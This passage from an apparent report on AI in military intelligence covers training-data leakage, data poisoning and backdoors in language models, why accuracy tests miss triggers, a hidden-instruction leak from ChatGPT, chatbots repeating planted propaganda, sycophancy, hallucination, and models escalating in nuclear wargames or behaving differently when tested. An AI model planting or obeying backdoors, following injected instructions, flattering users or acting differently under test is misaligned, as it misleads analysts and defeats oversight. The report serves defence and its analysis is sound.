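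*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker compares the model's prediction error on the record with the errors of similar models, some trained with that record and some without it. If an adversary can tell that an intelligence model was trained on one of his own messages, he knows that someone intercepted it and can stop using that channel, even if the model never reveals the text.

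Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a strong version of the attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained language models with up to a billion parameters on web text, along with many comparison models. The attack worked, but under practical conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker can be more accurate by picking out only the clearest cases. For example, if the scores for records inside and outside the training set follow bell curves of equal width with an AUC of 0.7, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate finds just under 6% of the training records. If half the records tested are from the training set, about 85% of those picked out will be correct.

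*Reconstruction* means recovering a training example that the attacker does not have. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training set, and found 94 near copies of training images. That is fewer than three per 10,000 images tested, even though these were the images most likely to be memorised, and the model is now old. A detector that outputs only boxes and scores reveals much less to an outsider. But someone who steals the detector's file can examine the numbers in it directly, and researchers have used such numbers to recover recognisable training images from small networks trained on few pictures.

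Even with rates this low, a model needs at least the classification of the most secret data in its training set, whether or not it has passed an extraction test. Passing shows only that one extraction method failed, and someone who steals a copy can try any method invented later. The model's abilities also reveal information even if it has memorised nothing. For example, a detector with a label for an unannounced launcher reveals that its owner has pictures of one.

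Training a model on classified reports also makes access rules ineffective, because an access list cannot hide a top secret report in the training data from a user of the model who is cleared only for secret material. Telling the model to refuse certain questions is a weak substitute, since users can rephrase them. It is safer to keep the reports out of the training data and have a search program answer each query by fetching only documents that the user is allowed to read.

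### How exposure spoils a forecast

Suppose a missile force has 50 sites, the other side's satellites watch 20 of them, and the force moves launchers to five sites before an attack. If it chooses the five at random, there is a 93% chance that the satellites are watching at least one of them. When the analysts see nothing, they can reasonably cut the odds of an attack to about a fifteenth. A 1% forecast then falls to 0.07%.

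If the force learns which sites are watched, it will use five of the other 30. The analysts will then see nothing whether or not an attack is coming, so the forecast should stay at 1%, but their program will still cut it to 0.07%. They will not be able to detect the change from past records, which is true of any indicator that an adversary has learned to avoid.

A crew with a stolen detector can also use it to test camouflage, by photographing its own vehicles under various nets, running the pictures through the detector and keeping the net with the lowest score. The owner would see only that the detector had stopped finding launchers, as it would if none were there. An office that suspects a leak should therefore not wait for proof before it changes what it watches and stops treating a lack of detections at the exposed sites as reassuring.

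Exposed data can also help an adversary check its predictions, which is the feedback step of the intelligence cycle. Slayton notes that Centcom's commander warned troops in July 2026 that Iran was using footage from their phones to judge how well its strikes had worked.

### Protections and their costs

*Access by need* would have met Chiulli's main objection. The system checks each request against the user's clearance and current task, and access ends on a fixed date unless a supervisor renews it. At Advana, automatic expiry would have caught the 14 contractors without anyone reading a form. But security measures also slow soldiers down. An earlier version of the NGC2 tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login. Strict separation can also cause intelligence errors.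 The analyst's remark about the school at Minab stayed in a tool that had no connection to the target database, and stricter separation between systems would isolate more remarks like it.

*Separate models by classification* keep secret data away from users who lack clearance, but give those users a weaker model. If an agency has 6,000 unclassified images of a vehicle, 3,000 secret ones and 1,000 top secret ones, its top secret model can learn from all 10,000 but its unclassified model from only 6,000. The missing images will often be the best pictures of the newest equipment, so the soldiers most likely to meet that equipment may have the weakest detector for it. However, an enemy is most likely to capture a detector that flies on a drone, which is a reason to keep secret data out of it.

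*Logging* lets investigators find out who opened what, but somebody has to read the logs. If 10,000 people each make 50 requests a day and a monitoring program wrongly flags 0.1% of those requests, it raises 500 false alarms a day. Reviewers could start with bulk downloads and requests outside a person's task. The logs need as much protection as the data because they also show what analysts are interested in.

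*Removing identifying data* works for names and phone numbers in a report if the context doesn't identify the person. It works badly for movements, because a nameless track that starts every morning at a barracks is still recognisable as a soldier's. Deleting the place and date from training images also creates a problem for testers, who need both to split the data. The agency can store these fields in a separate table that the testers can open but the labelling contractor cannot.

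### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a program releases. Take two collections of data that are identical except that one of them includes a certain record. A procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

P(result with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without the record)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number ε sets the strength, and smaller is stronger. If an attacker thinks the chance that a record is in the data is 50%, then with ε = 0.1 no result can raise his estimate above about 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all. (Methods for training large models usually allow a tiny additional probability that the limit fails.)

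The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise. For a count, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 when ε = 0.1. The noise is as large for a rare object as for a common one.

| Object | True count | Average error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Older launcher | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| New launcher | 20 | 10 | 50% |

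Training a model privately works on the same principle. The program limits how much each example can change the model's parameters in one step, adds up the changes and then adds noise. If a step includes 1,000 trucks that change the parameters in the same direction, the noise hardly matters, but it can hide the change from five new launchers. The limit also takes more away from the unfamiliar examples that a warning office cares most about, because the model makes larger errors on them and they would otherwise cause larger changes.

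Google used differential privacy from the start when training VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters. Google could not detect any memorised text in the model, but found it only about as useful as ordinary models about five years older.

The guarantee also applies to only one record, and an agency usually has many records of the same secret. With 20 photographs of one hidden site and ε = 0.1 for each, the combined limit is *e*², so the site's presence can make a result up to 7.4 times as likely. In the counting example, protecting the whole site as strongly as one photograph would take 20 times as much noise. An agency is therefore better off using differential privacy for statistics it wants to share widely, and relying on locked-down models for rare threats. Even for shared statistics, it has to decide whose secret it is protecting. Differential privacy could have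 hidden whether any one soldier was on Strava's heat map, but a base with hundreds of runners would still have shown up.

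## Finding corrupted or planted data

An adversary who knows what a system reads can try to tamper with its training data, a finished model from a supplier, or the live inputs, meaning the images, signals and reports it processes in use. A corrupted model can cause errors in every unit that has a copy, whereas a deceptive input affects only the outputs that depend on it.

### Poisoned training documents

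Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. If it only makes the model perform worse, an ordinary test will usually reveal the problem. Poisoning can also plant a *backdoor*, which is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until a *trigger*, such as a rare phrase or a mark on a vehicle, appears in its input. The model then does something the attacker chose.

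Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and trained three models for each combination, making 72 in total.

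They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that could come next at each point. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably broken text. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Reaching 0.1%, a share used in earlier work, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

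The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular task. Souly and colleagues trained one of Meta's Llama models to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well this worked.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the safety training that commercial models go through later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* states that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size", but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. Training a model to overlook one type of launcher might take more examples than training it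 to produce gibberish.

### When clean data brings out the poison

Testing each contractor's data separately before adding it to the rest can miss planted data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

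Their explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training can link German with either. It tends to pick the task, which is the larger part of the input, and ordinary questions contain no number task. The clean lists show the task without the hidden trait, so training links the trait with the name instead. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

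*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*))

*L* is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears with the trigger, and *P* and *N* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. For illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With these values, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

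The effect also appeared in a small program that reads handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The program then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. In both cases, the program almost always misread patched images of 0 to 4 as 7.

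The models were small, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. With enough of it, the attack worked on one of the language models without any clean data. But a batch of images could evidently pass when tested alone and still do harm in the full collection, so testers also have to examine the model trained on the mixture. The finding doesn't conflict with that of Souly and colleagues, because their pretraining runs always mixed the poisoned documents with clean text.

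### Why an accuracy test misses a trigger

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 launchers, and a backdoor makes the detector ignore any launcher with a certain painted mark. If one launcher in 100,000 has that mark by chance, the test set has a 1% chance of including one. If it did include one, the extra miss would raise the miss rate from, say, 10% to 10.1%, which looks like ordinary variation. The adversary can still paint the mark on every launcher he sends to the border.

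A larger test of the same sort hardly helps, because the attacker picks a trigger that normal data does not contain. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned did about as well on standard tests as unpoisoned ones, and phrases that resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Random guessing won't find the trigger either. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10¹⁵ combinations, and a tester who tried a million a second would need about 32 years to try them all.

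### Models from suppliers

Buyers often receive a model without its training data, so they have to search the model itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text freely, since it may reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always give a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the rule of thumb for zero errors, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 23%. At that rate, if one supplied model in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 4% of the scanner's alarms would be correct. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the scanner would work on leading commercial models.

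Signs of a backdoor can also be very faint. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 texts generated by a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter had anything to do with the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers about 800 backdoored models for comparing methods of finding triggers. Ranking candidate phrases by how often they caused the bad behaviour recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. Three methods that adjust a phrase step by step never recovered it, but they found other phrases that made the model misbehave. However, ranking can find the trigger only if it is among the candidates and the tester knows which misbehaviour to look for.

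Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the problem starts earlier, when commercial foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) are trained. Military and safety-critical engineering requires *traceability*, a record of every component and its origin, but these models learn from web pages of unknown origin and from the ratings of workers whom the buyer can't identify. Any of those pages or workers could introduce a backdoor, and attackers could bypass any safeguards an armed force later adds through fine-tuning. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military systems may need to be insulated from commercial models altogether.

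The best argument against separate military models is that they would remove less of the risk than it seems. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still be inaccurate and could still leak its training data. It would probably also need a great deal of public text, because few armed forces have enough of their own. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* adds that military AI does not create vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be graver. An adversary may also have easier options than tampering with models. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, found that many attacks designed to hide objects from military AI are infeasible because they require too much knowledge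 or impractical access. Older forms of deception, such as dummy launchers, require neither and work as well against a detector built in-house as against a bought one.

This reply is convincing for language models but less so for detectors, because an agency can train detectors on its own satellite images with labellers it has vetted. The RAND finding also concerns hidden objects, so it is little evidence about backdoors in a purchased model.

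The Pentagon is instead using commercial models to run GenAI.mil. A January 2026 memo from Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force, The Nation reported. Israel is probably further along in building its own models, according to the Haaretz reporter Omer Benjakob in NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), but he thinks it has a different reason, which is to avoid losing a model because the supplier objects to the war.

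### Decoys and false signals

An adversary can deceive a system through its live inputs without access to the model. In one video released by Russia, a drone homes in on what looks like a Ukrainian M270 rocket launcher. According to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, the launcher was a decoy designed by Victor Talanov. A person may have chosen the target by eye, so the case does not show that the decoy fooled an AI system.

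Decoys also corrupt the record of what a strike achieved. In April 2026 American analysts were unsure how many of the Iranian launchers hit by strikes were dummies, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*. Suppose a country has 200 real launchers, and strikes destroy 60 of them along with 40 dummies. A database that counts all 100 as real will show 100 launchers remaining instead of 140, and forecasts that use that figure will understate the threat.

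The evidence that such tricks confuse software is mostly expert opinion. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty with aircraft camouflaged by tyres laid on their wings, but gave no test result. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on empty concrete as lures, but there is no public measure of how well they work.

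Radio signals can serve as decoys too. The American ADM-160 is a small unmanned craft that imitates an aircraft on radar. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage that provides the clearest evidence yet of its use over Iran. The wreckage proves that the decoys flew, but not whether an Iranian radar crew, let alone an AI system, mistook one for a real aircraft.

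### Planted reports

There is direct evidence that false reports can fool AI systems, though the systems were civilian chatbots. According to one false story, a Danish student died in an attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about the story in several languages. The answers in English and French correctly rejected it, but those in Danish, Finnish and Slovenian confirmed it.

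A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted page within hours, even if its training data is clean. Miller's *AI Manipulation* therefore treats this as a separate problem from poisoned training data. It is also easier to fix, since blocking the page removes it from later answers.

How often chatbots repeat such material depends heavily on the questions they are asked. Miller co-wrote a study for the British think tank Demos that collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian propaganda organisation. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focuses on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested claims, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the Kremlin-aligned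 version in about 70% of answers. But the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda, a network of hundreds of pro-Russian sites, in response to only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critique of the Demos study, objects that the questions were leading and that the results don't prove a deliberate Russian plan to rig chatbots. The first objection applies to most of these tests. They resemble a test set full of launchers, so their percentages overstate how often an ordinary question would get a planted answer. Intelligence questions are not ordinary, however. An analyst who asks about a small border town in a language with few news outlets is in much the same position as GDI's researchers.

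Planted text can contain instructions rather than false claims. ExecutiveGov mentions an experiment in which a document with hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. A program that reads outside documents should therefore be unable to send files anywhere.

### What is known from military use

In the closest military case, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The system had access to both intercepted communications and open sources. The article presents the incident as an example of the risk of mixing such data, and does not attribute the error to sabotage.

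No armed force is publicly known to have poisoned another's training data or planted a backdoor in its model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list models that would turn against allied forces when a trigger appears, but they cite only experimental evidence for such hidden behaviour. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' data, but does not report that it has done so. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a successful attacker would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

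Planted material can fool people even when no model is involved. In a NATO experiment in late 2025, experienced planners ordered military action in a fictional region because of one fabricated news video, even though they also had accurate reports. This account, published in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, comes from the company that made the video and sells software for detecting such fakes.

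### Four checks

*Provenance records* state who supplied each training example, who labelled it and when. If investigators discover that one contractor planted 250 documents, they can remove everything from that contractor and retrain the model. The records should also include a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the code was calculated, so it can't reveal poisoned data that was there from the start. It is also no use when the buyer reaches the model over a network, because the supplier can change the model overnight.

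For open sources, checking provenance means finding where a story was first published. If forty websites copy one story, they amount to a single report, and counting them as forty would create false confirmation. GDI suggests excluding sites attributed to hostile states. This would help, but the Pravda network also uses Wikipedia, which few offices would want to block.

*Comparing sensors* works best when an adversary can't easily fake all their readings at once. Suppose half of the launcher-shaped objects in an area are dummies, and a thermal camera detects engine heat from 80% of the real launchers and 10% of the dummies. A warm object is 89% likely to be real, and a cold one 18%. If the adversary puts heaters in the dummies and 80% of them become warm, the camera no longer helps tell real launchers from dummies. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*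 describes a drone that uses a similar check, comparing satellite-navigation signals with its onboard sensors to protect against false altitude signals meant to make it self-destruct.

Analysts have limited time to check sensors against each other. The Modern War Institute argues that decoys need only be good enough, even against a well-equipped enemy, because the enemy has limited capacity to process what its sensors collect. Requiring sensors to agree before raising an alarm also lets an adversary suppress every alarm by jamming one sensor. When sensors disagree, a warning office should therefore show the sighting as disputed rather than discard it.

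*Held-out trusted data* is data that the agency gathered and labelled itself and that no supplier has seen. Testing a model on it after every update reveals broad damage but not a backdoor, because the data doesn't contain the trigger. To look for backdoors, the agency can run a second detector, trained on data from different sources, and send an analyst the image tiles on which the two disagree. These should include any tile showing a launcher with a trigger painted on it. If the detectors disagree on 0.5% of 100,000 tiles a day, reviewing those 500 tiles at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. The method is less promising for two language models, which were probably trained on many of the same web pages.

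*Watching for sudden changes in output* takes little effort. If a detector normally finds about 50 launchers a day in a region and one day finds ten, chance is not a plausible explanation. But if a trigger hides a single launcher, the count drops from 50 to 49 and nobody will notice. A sudden drop may also come from snow, a software update or a real withdrawal. Rerunning the detector on the trusted images helps to tell these causes apart. If it now misses launchers it used to find in them, the model has changed. If it still finds them, the cause lies in the new images or on the ground. That cause could still be a trigger painted on 40 launchers, so someone has to look at the new images before the office reports that the launchers have gone.

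## Checking what a language model writes

A language model can turn genuine reports into a false brief without any interference from an adversary. In a typical decision-support system, a search program retrieves documents relevant to an officer's question, and the model summarises them, ranks possible targets or actions and drafts a justification. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Centcom used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An Anthropic official quoted in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* worried that the company had never validated the model for compiling target lists.

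### From "possibly" to "confirmed"

Suppose a truck driver tells an intelligence officer that he saw two covered vehicles at Depot 14 one night, and the officer reports them as "possibly missile launchers". Two other offices repeat this in their daily summaries. Three days later the driver decides they were cranes, and the officer files a correction. A staff officer who already expects launchers there then asks a language model about the depot.

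| Step | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | "Two covered vehicles, possibly missile launchers" | None |
| Retrieval | The report, the two summaries that repeat it, and a three-year-old report of launchers at the depot | The correction is missing |
| Summary | "Two missile launchers at Depot 14" | "Possibly" has gone |
| Combination | "Three recent reports place two missile launchers at Depot 14" | One source counts as three |
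| Draft | "Two launchers of the 4th Missile Brigade are at Depot 14" | No document names a brigade |
| Final brief | "Confirmed: two launchers of the 4th Missile Brigade are at Depot 14" | The wording matches what the officer expected |

The retrieval error comes from the way the search works. A common design cuts documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The old report contains "missile launchers" and "Depot 14", so it might get a similarity of 0.8. The correction, "the driver now believes they were cranes", mentions neither and might get 0.5. Similarity measures whether two texts share a subject, so an out-of-date passage can still score highly. Storing each correction with the report it corrects,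 and always retrieving the two together, would prevent this particular error.

Splitting documents into passages can also separate a qualifier from its claim before the model reads anything. If the sentence "he saw them only at night, from the road" falls into the next passage, the search may not retrieve it. The model may then drop a word such as "possibly", because a summary leaves out most words. The risk grows when one office summarises another's summary. If each rewriting preserves a qualifier 95% of the time, it survives five rewritings only 77% of the time.

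The nearest measurement comes from GDP.pdf, which tests how well models read long professional documents, including their footnotes and exclusions. The test uses 100 documents with 4,592 pages and 1,275 grading criteria. In September the best model met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. A single missed criterion fails a task, so a model could meet 92% of the criteria and still get roughly that score, assuming that each document is one task with about 13 criteria and that failures are independent. The test also counts other kinds of errors, so it doesn't measure how often models lose qualifiers.

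Grabo described how repeating a single source can create false confirmation, and a language model can add to the problem. If the office saves the finished brief in the same database, next week's search may retrieve it as a fourth report of launchers.

The brigade's name is an invented fact, often called a hallucination. A model writes by choosing likely next tokens, and a unit's name is likely to follow "two launchers of the" whether or not the file contains one. An invented name is harder to notice than an obvious gap because it makes the brief look better researched.

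### Guessing instead of abstaining

The best-known current measure of this tendency is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions from six civilian fields, such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A grading model then sorts the answers into correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The "hallucination rate" is

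*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The scores on the same page imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

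The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions Astra didn't get right, not among all its answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. If Astra got 65% right (a figure assumed here), its wrong answers would be 59% of the remaining 35%, or about 21% of all questions. The table gives the same calculation for three models with published figures, leaving aside partly correct answers. The first two models are old and were tested on a somewhat different set of questions, but their results show how little the rate reveals on its own.

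| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 11% | 5% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it also got far fewer questions right, so an answer from either was about equally likely to be wrong. A model could get a rate of zero by never answering. The first figure for Gemini 4 Carbon is calculated from its published net score of 54, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

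The test also measures recall from memory, while the model in the depot example is given a file to work from. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal assignments, is a closer match. Its graders check each document against the source files, and a model gets no credit for a task if it makes one material invention. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra, the model with the 59% hallucination rate, leads this test with more than twice the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.2. An office that chose its model by hallucination rate alone could easily choose badly.

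None of these tests uses intelligence reports. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on its vendors' benchmarks and cannot independently evaluate such models at the scale it needs. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but as of August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

### Answers that please the user

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. As a result, chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision-support system might understate the expected harm to civilians when an accurate figure would hinder the mission.

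Washington Technology describes two experiments from early 2026. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot, in its default manner, affected people much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Researchers at Wharton found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of these effects but not their size among trained analysts.

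Bayes' rule would predict the Princeton result. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 60% chance of launchers at the depot, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The file holds ten independent pieces of evidence. Five are twice as likely if launchers are there, and five are half as likely. They cancel out, so the officer should stay at 60%. If the model supplies only three of the favourable pieces, all of them genuine, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the officer becomes 92% sure.

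In the depot example, the officer might have asked the model to "draft the case for striking Depot 14". A one-sided answer to that request follows the instruction and isn't flattery. An office can tell flattery from following instructions by asking the model a neutral question several times, sometimes adding that the officer expects launchers and sometimes that the officer doubts they are there. If the assessment changes with the officer's opinion while the file stays the same, the model is agreeing with the user.

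### Simulated nuclear crises

When a model ranks possible actions, it may also favour forceful ones. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a bluff. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

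Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated GPT-5.2's lesser choices to it twice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story.

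Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different figure in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

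Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because Payne's study counted games, while the other counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of resulting in nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up, such as opponents who reacted to each other, or from differences between the models.

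Payne's set-up encouraged escalation in several ways. The states were fictional and the games had victory conditions, so a leader who gave way could lose. The instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk. One scenario told the aggressor that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to press on. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and argues that simulations are useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

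The answers are also unstable, which is a problem if they are read as forecasts. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of the answers when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrine. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Models may also answer differently when they are being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates.

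Neither simulation can therefore give the probability that a real crisis would turn nuclear, or that a model inside a military system would recommend nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested. The instability is the more useful finding for a staff. If a model recommends a strike in two runs out of five, an officer who asks once has a 40% chance of seeing that recommendation, with no sign that the opposite answer is more common. Asking five times, with and without the deadline, would reveal the variation in minutes.

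### What a model can read

If a model doesn't summarize the documents, often nobody will. Maven processes 6 million pages in a day, which would take 15,000 analysts reading 400 pages each. People also have trouble finding contradictions between documents held in different offices. A file of 1,000 reports contains 499,500 pairs, and nobody will compare them all. A model that processes the whole file could detect that the driver's correction conflicts with the two daily summaries.

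Looking for contradictions in a file is a good use for a fallible model because a person can check the result quickly. If the model flags a contradiction that isn't there, an analyst loses the few minutes it takes to read both passages. If it misses one, the staff are usually no worse off than before, provided they don't assume the file is consistent because the model flagged nothing.

The public evidence comes mostly from legal work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal software firm, as saying that GPT-6 Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions", an ability that would suit intelligence work well. The remark comes from a customer and appeared in OpenAI's own announcement. Harvey LAB-AA is better evidence because it tests whether a model can find the relevant facts across many source files.

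### Checks on a draft

An office can require every claim in a draft to link to the passage that supports it. Software can then confirm that the passage exists and that any quotation matches it word for word. This check would catch the reference to the 4th Missile Brigade, because no passage mentions it. It would miss "confirmed", which links to a real report, so somebody has to open the link to see that the word in the report is "possibly". Each link should also carry an identifier for the original source, so that readers can see that the three reports of launchers all came from one truck driver.

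Opening every link takes time, but a small random sample is a weak check. If two of a brief's 40 claims are wrong, a reviewer who opens ten links at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one. It makes more sense to open every link behind the claims that the recommendation depends on. The links also don't show what the search failed to retrieve, so the reviewer needs to search separately for corrections and contrary reports.

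Uncertainty is easier to preserve in a data field than in prose. The officer who files the report can mark the identification as "possible" in a separate field, and the software can carry that field into every summary and block any draft that uses a stronger word unless an analyst gives a reason and signs it. Each claim needs its own field. In the driver's report, the number of vehicles is fairly certain but their type is not, and one label for the whole report would hide that difference. Offices also have to agree on what the words mean, because one may write "possible" where another would write "probable".

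A second model can compare the draft with the sources. It should come from a different developer, since a copy of the first model is likely to repeat its mistakes. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) tested an early form of this idea, in which several models work together to find gaps in one model's knowledge. If a drafting model makes 20 unsupported claims in a month and the checker catches 80% of them, four remain.

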